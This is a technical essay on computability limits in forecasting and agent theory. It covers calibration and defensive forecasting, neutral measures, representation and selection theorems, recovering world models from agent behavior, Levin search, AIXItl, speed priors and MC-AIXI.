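If rainy and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated over all days, but not over the odd days alone. A *checking rule* selects the days on which to test calibration, and may use the past weather to do so. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Rakesh Vohra proved in 2003 that for any countable list of checking rules, some randomized forecaster is calibrated on the days each rule selects, whatever the weather.

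Belot calls a forecaster *computably calibrated* if it passes every computable checking rule. There are countably many such rules, so the theorem covers them all. However, no program can be computably calibrated on every sequence, even if it flips coins. Putnam's construction, applied to the program's forecasts averaged over its coin flips, produces a computable sequence on which these averages never assign the actual weather a probability above 51%. One computable rule selects exactly the rainy days and another exactly the dry ones. To be calibrated on both, the forecasts would have to approach 100% on nearly all rainy days and 0% on nearly all dry days, which the averages rule out. The theorem's forecaster for all computable rules is therefore noncomputable.

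*Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that any two forecasters who meet a criterion of this kind on the same sequence must agree in the long run.

With a short list of rules, a program can run several calibrated forecasters. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) considers groups of cases that may overlap. Three groups give at most eight combinations of membership, and a separate forecaster can handle each one. The maximum number of combinations doubles with each new group, so this method loses its good error rate if the number of groups grows even as slowly as log T, where T is the number of forecasts.

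### Deterministic forecasts and blurred checks

Dawid's sequence depends on a sharp cutoff at 50%. Ordinary calibration also treats 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. If half of all days are rainy and the forecasts are all very close to 50% but never repeat, each forecast forms its own group and the average error is about 0.5. *Smooth calibration* avoids this by giving nearby forecasts nearly equal weight in every check. Sham Kakade and Dean Foster proved in 2004 that a deterministic forecaster can achieve a similar property called *weak calibration*.

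Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, give a simple way to do this. Imagine a skeptic who bets against the forecasts. Before each forecast, the skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, and S must be continuous. If the forecaster then announces p, the skeptic gains S(p)(1 − p) if it rains and −S(p)p if it does not. The forecaster can always prevent a gain:

- If S is zero somewhere, announce a p at which S(p) = 0.
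- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. The skeptic gains nothing if it rains and loses if it doesn't.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0.

A continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign, so one of these cases always holds. The forecasts will be calibrated if the skeptic is one who would grow rich from any miscalibration. In one version, S(p) is the sum of past errors, each weighted by how close its forecast was to p. Vovk and colleagues ran this version, halving the search interval ten times to find each forecast.

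No program can find an exact zero of every computable function S, but a close approximation is enough, as it is for a logical inductor's prices. On day n, a program can search for a forecast that keeps the skeptic's gain below 2⁻ⁿ whatever the weather, so the total gain stays below 1.

These forecasts approach 50% against Dawid's sequence. It still rains exactly when they are below 50%, but as Vovk and colleagues point out, nobody who measures the forecasts with finite precision can detect the pattern.

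The best rate for smooth calibration is known to be on the order of √T, where T is the number of days. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, describe a deterministic algorithm that Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues published in 2025. On every sequence, adjustments totaling at most 2√T + 1 would make its forecasts perfectly calibrated. Over 10,000 days, that is at most 201, or about 0.02 per day. Ji and Gu prove that no forecaster, even a randomized one, can improve on the order of √T.

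To prove this, Ji and Gu use a rainmaker that raises the chance of rain when it has rained more than forecast and lowers it when it has rained less. A fair coin would not be enough, because a forecaster could offset past errors by moving its forecasts slightly away from 50%. With Ji and Gu's rainmaker, that adjustment creates new errors that a smooth check detects.

*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for computing the total adjustment exactly when cases have equal weights and definite outcomes, like the days in a weather record. Without either condition, the problem is NP-hard.

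### More than two outcomes

With two outcomes, a deterministic forecaster needs only to find where a function of one variable crosses zero, but with more outcomes it must find a fixed point in several dimensions. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. If a program could produce weakly calibrated forecasts in time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the precision, it could also find approximate Nash equilibria quickly, and every PPAD problem would then have a fast randomized algorithm.

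Foster and Hart show how calibrated forecasts lead players to approximate equilibria in games. Suppose the players all see the same deterministic forecast of everyone's strategies, and each plays a nearly best reply that varies continuously with it. The forecast c then determines the strategies they play, β(c). Calibration makes c close to β(c) in most rounds, so in those rounds the players are nearly best replying to each other.

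*High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025), by Binghui Peng, notes that this hardness result depends on the forecasts being deterministic. Peng showed that for any fixed accuracy, the time a randomized forecaster needs grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes. Some researchers had conjectured that randomized forecasters would need exponential time too.

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives a much simpler algorithm. Each day it stores a new average of the past outcomes, with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, ..., starting from the most recent outcome. It then picks one of the stored averages at random, using the same weights, and announces it. After three days, for example, the latest outcome has 65% of the weight, the one before it 22% and the first 13%. For d outcomes, reaching an average error of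 ε takes d^(O(1/ε)) days, where O(1/ε) means at most a constant times 1/ε. The method needs no fixed point, and it works equally well for forecasting rain in d cities at once.

### A measure that no sequence can refute

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the idea behind deterministic defensive forecasting to Leonid Levin. In the 1970s, Levin proved the broader result that there is a *neutral* probability measure on infinite sequences of bits, meaning one relative to which every sequence passes every randomness test. The fair-coin measure is not neutral, because the sequence of all zeros fails its tests.

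A test gives each sequence x a score, t(x, μ), for how strongly it counts against the measure μ. The average score under μ is at most 1, so a score of 1,000 or more has probability at most 1/1,000. A program computes the score from below, using better and better approximations of μ. A universal test is at least as strict as any other, up to a constant factor. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), by Péter Gács, proves that for some measure, every sequence scores at most 1 on the universal test.

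The proof starts with two sequences, x and y, and gives x probability w and y probability 1 − w. The average score is at most 1, so for each w at least one sequence with positive probability passes, meaning it scores at most 1. At w = 1 this must be x, and at w = 0 it must be y. The values of w at which x passes form a closed set, as do those for y, and together the two sets cover the interval from 0 to 1. An interval cannot be split into two disjoint non-empty closed sets, so both sequences pass at some w. For more sequences, a consequence of Sperner's lemma replaces the interval argument. Compactness then extends the result from finite sets of sequences to all sequences at once. Canel (2026), in *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, instead follows Adam Day and Joseph Miller's proof, which uses Kakutani's theorem.

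Without compactness, a neutral measure may not exist. For example, no probability measure on the whole numbers is neutral, because any such measure must give large numbers very little probability, and a test can give those numbers arbitrarily high scores.

A neutral measure cannot be computable. If it were, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence that the measure gives probability zero, and a test could give that sequence an unlimited score.

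*Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) explains that the same argument rules out any oracle that holds exactly the information in a neutral measure. Such an oracle would compute the measure, and a program could recover the oracle from any approximations of the measure. A test could then use the oracle to carry out Putnam's construction. Tests can therefore access a neutral measure only through approximations, which don't always show whether a forecast is below 50%. The measure's conditional probabilities are deterministic forecasts, so Dawid's rule defines a sequence against them, but that sequence also passes every test.

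Some neutral measures are limit-computable. If a measure gives some sequence a score above 1, a program can eventually detect this from an approximation of the measure and the beginning of the sequence. The program can therefore search the space of measures the same way it searches a square for a Brouwer fixed point. Levin's theorem guarantees that the search never rules out every measure, so the program's guesses converge to a neutral one.

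## Do representation and selection theorems construct agents?

The forecasters and agents described so far begin with a prior or a procedure that determines what they do. A *representation theorem* instead starts with choices that obey certain axioms and proves that there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent acts as if it maximized expected utility.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the agent chooses between *lotteries*, which give prizes with known probabilities. There are three axioms:

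- The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never run in a circle.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change that.

An agent obeys these axioms exactly when it ranks the lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

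Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities. According to *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), it was meant to give statistics a strictly behavioral foundation. Savage's agent chooses between *acts*, which assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. The central axiom is the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same outcomes whenever an event does not happen, those shared outcomes should not affect the choice between them. Savage also requires preferences to be complete, transitive and rich in detail. It follows that the agent has a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is unique in the same sense as before.

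Many people violate these axioms. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) gives a well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais. Some people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function fits both.

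### Measuring a probability

Savage's way of finding a probability needs no utilities. If Ann would rather win a prize when it rains than win the same prize when a coin lands heads, she considers rain more probable than heads.

Several tosses of a coin that Ann considers fair give a finer scale. Ten tosses have n = 1,024 equally probable results. Let k be the largest number of results that, taken together, she considers no more probable than rain. Her probability of rain then lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n, and Savage's proof defines it as the limit of k/n as n grows. If Ann's choices fit a probability of 0.317, the measurement goes like this:

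| Tosses | Equal parts (n) | Parts no more probable than rain (k) | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 7 | 128 | 40 | 0.3125 to 0.3203 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 324 | 0.3164 to 0.3174 |

Each extra toss requires only one more question, because k becomes either 2k or 2k + 1. Ten answers therefore determine the probability to within a thousandth. Neth shows that this method needs much weaker axioms than Savage's. Neth's axioms constrain only choices between bets on the same two prizes, so they also cover people with Allais's preferences.

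The method is an algorithm with a known error, but it takes Ann's choices as input. A program with access to those choices can compute her probabilities, so an agent whose choices are computable must have computable probabilities. No program can compute a coherent prior over arithmetic, so no program can make all the choices that are optimal under such a prior, however it breaks ties. The same holds for the noncomputable updates that Ackerman and colleagues built from halting times.

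### Limits of the measurement

A finite number of answers can't give the exact probability or confirm that Ann obeys the axioms, though a single cycle in her preferences shows that she violates them.

If Ann is a program that compares events by approximating their probabilities, she may run forever when two events are equally probable, as a planner may when two actions are equally good. She can avoid this by testing two overlapping claims at once, such as that rain is more probable than a set of 324 of the results and that it is less probable than a set of 325. At least one of these claims is true, and Ann will eventually confirm one that is.

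A deeper problem arises if every set of states counts as an event, as Savage allowed. Suppose the states are the whole numbers. Savage's richness axiom implies that if the number 7 has positive probability, one can divide the states into finitely many pieces, each less probable than 7 alone. But the piece that contains 7 must be at least as probable as 7. So 7 has probability zero, as does every other number, even though all of them together have probability 1. The probabilities are therefore only *finitely additive*, which means they add up correctly for finitely many separate events but not for infinitely many.

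Long-run frequency defines such probabilities for only some sets of numbers. It gives the even numbers probability 1/2, but it gives no value for the numbers that begin with the digit 1, which make up about 11% of the numbers up to 999 and about 56% of those up to 1,999. The proportion keeps swinging between these values forever. The agent needs a value for every such set, and all the values must be consistent with one another. The proof that this is possible uses a form of the axiom of choice, and the other standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove it. Such a proof could not produce a finite description of an agent.

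An agent can avoid this problem by considering fewer events, such as those that depend on finitely many coin tosses. Neth also describes an extra axiom that makes the probabilities add up over infinitely many events, as many theorems on convergence to the truth require.

### Who needs the theorem?

Representation theorems don't provide a way to produce the choices. Neth quotes the philosopher Michael Resnik's remark that people with preferences rich and orderly enough for the theorem do not need it, because "they will already prefer what it would advise them to prefer". The theorems don't help people who violate the axioms either. If probabilities are only patterns in a person's choices, these people have none. If probabilities are real features of the mind that choices reveal, the standard theorems can't be used to measure theirs.

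Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, consider an agent who must say whether a given number is prime. The number is prime in every possible state or in none, so under expected utility theory the agent should give the correct answer, but the theory provides no way to find it. Halpern and Pass propose that the agent choose among programs instead, weighing the quality of each program's answers against the computing resources it uses. The agent then needs beliefs about how fast and accurate the programs are, and still has to work out which program is the best choice.

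### Preferences a program can carry out

Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, ask what remains of consumer theory if every quantity, price and preference must be computable. A consumer's preference over bundles of goods is computable if there is a program that takes programs for the quantities in any two bundles and confirms that the first bundle is strictly better whenever that is true. If the first bundle is not strictly better, the program may run forever.

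Richter and Wong prove that such a preference always has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function gives such a preference. They construct the utility by listing bundles so that one of them falls between any two bundles of unequal value, and assigning the listed bundles fractions between 0 and 1 in order of preference. To find the utility of a new bundle, a program compares it with all the listed ones in parallel. Once the program confirms that the new bundle is better than one assigned 9/16 and worse than one assigned 5/8, the utility must lie between those two fractions. Further comparisons narrow the range as far as desired. The program never has to confirm that two bundles are equally good, which matters because indifference is generally not computable.

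Finding the best affordable bundle is harder. Georg Kreisel showed in 1958 that a computable utility function may have no computable maximum point. Richter and Wong avoid this problem by assuming that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Every budget then has a computable best bundle. If there is only one best bundle, a program can find it. If there are several, the quantity of some good varies among them, so one can fix that quantity at a suitable fraction and repeat the argument with one good fewer.

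This proof does not give one program for all budgets. For example, a consumer who treats tea and coffee as interchangeable should spend everything on whichever is cheaper. If the prices are equal, any split will do, but no single program can handle both equal prices and tiny differences in either direction, just as in matching pennies with tiny payoffs. Richter and Wong do obtain a single program when every budget has a unique best bundle.

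Earlier results were more negative. Gerald Kramer proved in 1974 that when there are infinitely many alternatives, no machine with finitely many internal states can compute a function that maps each menu of alternatives to its best members. The machine has to treat infinitely many alternatives alike, so it gives the same answer for at least two different one-item menus. *Recursive Rational Choice* (Lewis 1981) extends the negative result to Turing machines and alternatives described by computable real numbers. Even if a program can decide membership in each menu and in each set of best members, no program can decide in general which set belongs to which menu.

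Much of the difficulty in Lewis's proof comes from how it codes numbers. Each code is a program that prints approximations, and recognizing a valid code means determining whether a program halts on every input. Richter and Wong's consumer never has to do this, because its program only has to work on valid codes. The two results are therefore compatible.

Control theorists face a related problem when they prove that optimal policies exist for infinitely many states. Even if each state has a best action, the policy must pick one for every state in a way that is *measurable*, or regular enough for the policy's expected reward to be defined. *Measurable selection theorems* guarantee that such a policy exists under suitable conditions. Kazimierz Kuratowski and Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski proved the best-known one in 1965. Their proof approaches a best action in each state by repeatedly taking the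 first action on a countable list that is close enough. A program usually can't tell which actions are close enough, so the proof gives no algorithm. Kreisel's example shows that no general algorithm exists, since even a single state may have no computable best action. But as with equilibria, unique or nearly optimal choices are often easier to compute.

### What selection favors

In agent foundations, "selection theorem" has a different meaning. John Wentworth introduced the term in 2021 for results about which kinds of agents a process such as evolution, training or market competition will favor. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* defines them as results about an agent's *type signature*, which covers what its goals and beliefs are about, what form they take and how they fit together. Such a theorem need not mention selection and may just prove that every other kind of agent does worse.

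Coherence theorems are the standard example. Suppose an agent pays $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. The agent loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. If there are finitely many outcomes and finitely many bets, all with fractional payoffs, linear programming finds either a combination of accepted bets that loses in every outcome or a set of probabilities under which no accepted bet has an expected loss. The proof therefore provides an algorithm in the finite case. It can't provide one for bets on every sentence of arithmetic, because prices that avoid all sure losses would form a coherent prior, which no algorithm can compute.

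*Understanding Selection Theorems* lists the argument's assumptions: a measurable resource such as money, a set of possible world states, and actions that work like bets. It notes that a better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it. Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, adds that coherence theorems justify utilities only over outcomes the agent can bet on, but that researchers often apply them to entire histories of the world.

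Even an agent that never makes a bad trade may not have a single utility function. For example, an agent might accept a trade only if it loses neither apples nor pears. It will not swap 3 apples and 1 pear for 1 apple and 3 pears, or the reverse, so a single utility function would have to assign the two holdings equal utility. The agent prefers 4 apples and 1 pear to 3 apples and 1 pear, so 4 apples and 1 pear would need a higher utility than either holding. Yet the agent refuses to swap 1 apple and 3 pears for 4 apples and 1 pear. It behaves like a committee of two members with different utilities, each of whom can veto a trade.

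Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, proves much less than it is supposed to. It is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. It shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. That policy could be to do the same thing in every state, and such a policy hardly models the system.

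Wentworth repaired the theorem in 2021 by making the regulator store information before it knows what it will need. Suppose it sees ten tosses of a coin of unknown bias, writes itself a note, and only then learns which bet on the coin it faces. To choose well on every possible bet, it needs a note that distinguishes six heads from seven, because some bet is good in one case and bad in the other. The note can omit the order of the tosses. In general, the note must determine the updated probabilities. The theorem thus specifies what information a good regulator has to keep, but not how to compute it, and an encrypted note would work as well as a readable one. Wentworth regards forcing the regulator to write a note as somewhat artificial, since the theorem contains no process that selects regulators.

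### Extracting a model from an agent

Richens and colleagues go further and give a procedure for recovering a model of the environment from a capable agent's behavior. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can see which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states do not change. The agent receives a goal, such as a sequence of states to reach, and chooses its actions deterministically. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence of subgoals. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

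Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. To estimate p with N trials, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a threshold k and give the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can begin with action a and then try to reach s′ at most k times in N trials of a in s, or begin with a different action b and try to reach s′ more than k times.
2. Observe its first action, which commits it to one of the two.
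3. Raise k from 0 until the agent switches to the first alternative. Divide that k by N to estimate p.

If p is 0.33 and N is 10, the chance of at most two successes is 0.307 and the chance of at most three is 0.568. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. With 100 trials, it switches at k = 33, and a binary search would find the switch in about seven questions.

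An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only when the two chances are fairly close. N trials require goals of depth n = 2N + 1, and the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.33, 100 trials and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.05. A failure rate of 90% raises it to about 0.15, and increasing the trials to 900 brings it back to about 0.05. Rare events are harder to recover. If p is 0.001, the bound for 100 trials and a 10% failure rate is about 0.003, three times p, so the agent may know almost nothing about that event.

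Suppose an action succeeds with probability H, the halting sum, which no program can compute. If a program could choose actions for goals of every depth with any fixed failure rate below 100%, this procedure could use it to compute H, so no such program exists. Learning as it goes wouldn't help the agent, because its first action already commits it. For any one depth, a finite table would again be enough.

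Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from an agent's behavior if the agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in one step. For example, if every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever those effects were.

They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goal depth set to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold, but the procedure still worked. These agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behavior, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

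*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize, provided δ is below 1/2. The limit makes sense because an agent that flips a fair coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible chance, and its first action reveals nothing. In the example with p = 0.33, 100 trials and a 10% failure rate, the bound rises from 0.05 to about 0.075. Cifuentes also covers environments the agent sees only in part, and shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

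An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) concerns agents that adapt to changes in their environment rather than to new goals. An agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned which variables cause which. This is more than the 2025 theorem can recover. If two features of the environment always change together, the probabilities of moving between states may be enough for planning without revealing which feature influences the other, which someone would discover by changing one of them directly.

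### Behavior and internal structure

All these theorems are about what an agent does, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. A giant table listing the right first action for every goal would pass Richens and colleagues' test, and their procedure would extract accurate probabilities from it. Few people would say the table understands its environment. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, so nobody could build such a table for deep goals, but the proof does not depend on the table's size.

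Richens and colleagues accept that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that people use the term for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues mean an approximation of the environment's true probabilities, with a bound on the error. By that standard, their theorem establishes more than Savage's. One can fit beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, but this doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

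Working from behavior also has an advantage over inspecting a network's internals. Researchers who look for a model inside a network often train a second program to read it, and it can be unclear whether the model is in the network or in the second program. The extraction procedure needs no training and no access to the internals, but it can miss knowledge that the agent has and uses badly. To study what an agent believes, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that it acts nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is accurate. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, but it now assumes that the agent has one.

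Wentworth thinks the most important selection theorems will be about internal structure rather than optimal behavior. Evolution and training can only find designs that still work after small changes to their parameters or surroundings. In simulations, goals that vary in a modular way lead to organisms with modular structure, though Wentworth knew of no general theorem that explains this.

One of Wentworth's arguments for modularity is that designs tolerate small changes best when their parameters interact little. The calculation offered for this seems to support the opposite conclusion. It measures the breadth of an optimum by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, which shrinks as the interaction grows, and a smaller determinant means a broader optimum. For example, the region where x² + y² + 1.8xy stays below 0.01 has more than twice the area of the region where x² + y² does.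 A proof that selection favors modular agents would need a different argument.

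## What is computability in the limit worth?

Solomonoff's predictions, a nearly optimal AIXI, a coherent prior over arithmetic and some reflective oracles are all limit-computable. Programs can produce estimates that converge to them, but nobody can tell when an estimate is close. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of approximation is useful. Wyeth and colleagues write that programs can approximate their game-playing agents "arbitrarily closely". Sterkenburg objects that anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the program, and that any computable rule for stopping loses the universal guarantee. Mercier and colleagues hold that a finite reasoner has no use for an estimate without an error bound.

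### One history or every history

Suppose a forecaster has seen 100 bits and wants M's probability for the next one to within 0.01. For any given history the estimates converge, so after some stage they all lie within 0.01 of the right value. The largest such stage among the 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories works for all of them. Wyeth and colleagues are right in this sense, but nobody has a general way to find that stage. Their definition of limit-computable uses the phrase "arbitrary but unknown precision".

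A forecaster who keeps predicting needs a rule for when to stop the approximation, given any history. If the rule is computable, so are the resulting forecasts, and Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence in which each bit was given a probability of at most 0.51. On this sequence, M's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1, so the stopped forecasts eventually differ from M's by nearly 0.49 or more at every step. A computable rule that stops later only changes the sequence on which this happens. Flipping coins to decide when to stop doesn't help either, because the construction can use the average forecast. Sterkenburg's claim is therefore correct.

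Part of the guarantee still holds, however. Suppose an l-bit program prints the sequence, and the forecaster always runs it far enough to see the next bit before stopping. The estimate for the correct continuation then never falls below 2⁻ˡ. The estimates for the wrong continuations add up to at most 1 over the whole sequence, so they shrink to zero. If the forecaster rescales the two estimates to add up to 1, the forecasts converge to the correct bits. Stopping early therefore removes the guarantee only for sequences that take too long to compute. Putnam's sequence is one of these, because a program that prints it must compute each forecast before printing the opposite bit.

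Mercier and colleagues' objection applies even to a single history. If estimates only rise, each one is at least a lower bound, but estimates of a limit-computable probability may be too high or too low by any amount. They contrast this with large-sample statistics, where the proportion of heads after 10,000 tosses of a coin is within 0.01 of the true probability about 95% of the time. There is no similar rule for how accurate an estimate of a limit-computable prior is after a given amount of computing time.

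When a prior is computable only in the limit, the estimates that converge to it may still have useful properties. For example, no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor's daily prices, however far those prices are from their limits. So it goes too far to conclude that such a prior is as useless to us as one that arithmetic can't define.

The search for a reflective oracle offers less, because later stages may overturn its current answers. Two players who stop at different stages may therefore hold incompatible answers. In a game with two equilibria, one player might play its part in the first while the other plays its part in the second.

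### Powerful predictors that nobody can identify

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves that some computable predictors learn all the simple ones, but that any such predictor must be complex. Here a predictor predicts the next bit itself instead of giving a probability, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

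For any n, Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It stores the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then goes through those h programs in a fixed order, finds the first whose output matches the data, and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, and the predictor settles on one that prints the right sequence. Storing h takes about n bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

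A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity below n can't be much shorter than n bits. For any predictor, a slightly longer program prints the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the one predicted. If the predictor were much shorter than n bits, this sequence would have complexity below n, so the predictor would have to learn it, which is impossible because it gets every bit wrong.

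Legg's last theorem is that for large n, nobody can prove that any particular program is such a predictor. Let n be a billion, and suppose such a proof exists. A short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor. The search program needs only the rules of proof and the number n, which takes about 30 bits to write down. This would give the predictor a description far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the previous result. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, such proofs become impossible when n is on the order of 1,000. The theorem as stated assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the argument also requires that they prove no false statements about predictors.

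Beyond that limit, one of about 2ⁿ⁺¹ candidates for h gives a predictor that works, but no proof can show which one. These working predictors are computable, but nobody can build one and know that it works.

The sequences that require such complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. Legg also gives a short program, with no hidden number, that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all large n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next bit. This takes up to about 4 × 10¹² steps after 20 bits and 5 × 10²⁴ after 40. Any other computable time limit could replace 2ⁿ, so a predictor can be both simple and very general if its running time is not limited.

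### Searching with a time limit

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that divides its time among programs more carefully. *Levin search* applies to problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a factor of a large number. In phase i, it runs each program of length l, up to i bits, for 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps and checks any answer the program gives. No program's code begins with another's, so the phase takes at most 2ⁱ steps.

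If some l-bit program finds an answer and checks it in t steps, Levin search succeeds within 4 × 2ˡ × t steps. For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, this limit is about four billion steps. The factor 4 × 2ˡ does not grow with the size of the problem, so the search is as fast as any program that solves it, up to a constant factor. But the constant is enormous for any program of ordinary length, already reaching about 10²⁴¹ at 100 bytes.

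Levin search can tell when to stop because it can check the answer. A forecaster has no such check, since nothing confirms that 0.7 was the right probability. Hutter's *AIXItl* uses proofs instead. It considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision, and each program must output both an action and a claim about its expected future reward. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Go through all proofs up to a chosen length, and keep each program for which there is a proof that it never overstates its expected reward under AIXI's prior.
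2. At every step, run all the programs kept, and take the action recommended by the one with the highest claim.

The proof search takes time exponential in the maximum proof length, but AIXItl does it only once. Each decision then takes about 2ˡ × t steps, or 10³⁰ × t for programs of 100 bits. The claim AIXItl acts on is always at least as high as the claim of any other program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. A program that would act well has no influence if it lacks such a proof or its claim is too low. The guarantee also depends on AIXI's prior, so a dogmatic prior can make AIXItl as passive as AIXI.

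### Priors that penalize slow programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior*, published in 2002, builds the time limit into the probabilities. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* presents it as a way to scale Solomonoff's approach down until it becomes computable. In 2016 Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter analyzed the speed prior and proposed a variant:

S(x) = Σₚ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ / t(p, x)

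The sum covers every program p that prints a string beginning with x, where l(p) is the program's length and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. The sum is computable because slow programs contribute too little to matter, as in Geroch and Hartle's altered halting sum.

If an l-bit program prints x, the first n bits of a sequence, in t steps, then S(x) is at least 2⁻ˡ/t, and the total log loss is at most l + log₂ t bits. For a 100-bit program that takes n³ steps to print n bits, the loss after a million bits is at most about 160 bits, compared with 100 for M. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps, the bound rises by one bit with every prediction, so it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The sequence that Putnam's construction builds against S must be about this slow to compute, because otherwise the bound would limit the loss on it.

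Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that their variant of Schmidhuber's speed prior learns every probability distribution that a program can compute in polynomial time. Computing the variant may take doubly exponential time. Computing Schmidhuber's original version takes at most exponential time, but they proved only that it learns deterministic sequences that are computable in polynomial time. Neither version is computable in polynomial time.

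### An AIXI that ran

Joel Veness and colleagues built *MC-AIXI*, an agent that ran on ordinary computers, and published the full account in 2011. It replaces the universal prior with *context tree weighting*, a data compression method from 1995. Each context tree predicts the next bit from at most the last D bits. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with D, but they share so many branches that a program can update the mixture of all of them in about D steps per bit. To choose an action, MC-AIXI samples possible futures from this mixture, mostly for the actions that look best so far.

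If a tree with m leaves describes the source, the mixture loses at most about (m/2) log₂(n/m) + 3m bits more than that tree over n bits. For four leaves and 10,000 bits, that is about 34 bits. As the number of samples grows, the planner's choice converges to the best action under the mixture, up to a fixed horizon.

No such guarantee covers patterns that need a longer memory. In the sequence 10100100010000…, each run of zeros is one longer than the last. Once the runs are longer than D, the last D bits before each 1 are all zeros, but so are the last D bits before some of the zeros. A tree that uses only those D bits therefore can't predict when the next 1 will come.

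In the experiments, the agent started without the rules and learned to do well in small mazes, tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker. In a version of Pac-Man that showed only part of the maze, it improved with experience but still had obvious weaknesses.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction by having them predict the output of randomly generated programs one symbol at a time. On sequences drawn from a mixture, the predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture itself. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the Bayesian predictions without updating an explicit prior. To make the mixture computable, they limited the programs' length, running time and output length. As these limits grow, the mixture approaches M.

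The programs were written in a toy language with seven instructions. Each ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. Grau-Moya and colleagues compared several kinds of network, including transformers (the type behind most language models) and LSTMs (an older type that reads a sequence one symbol at a time).

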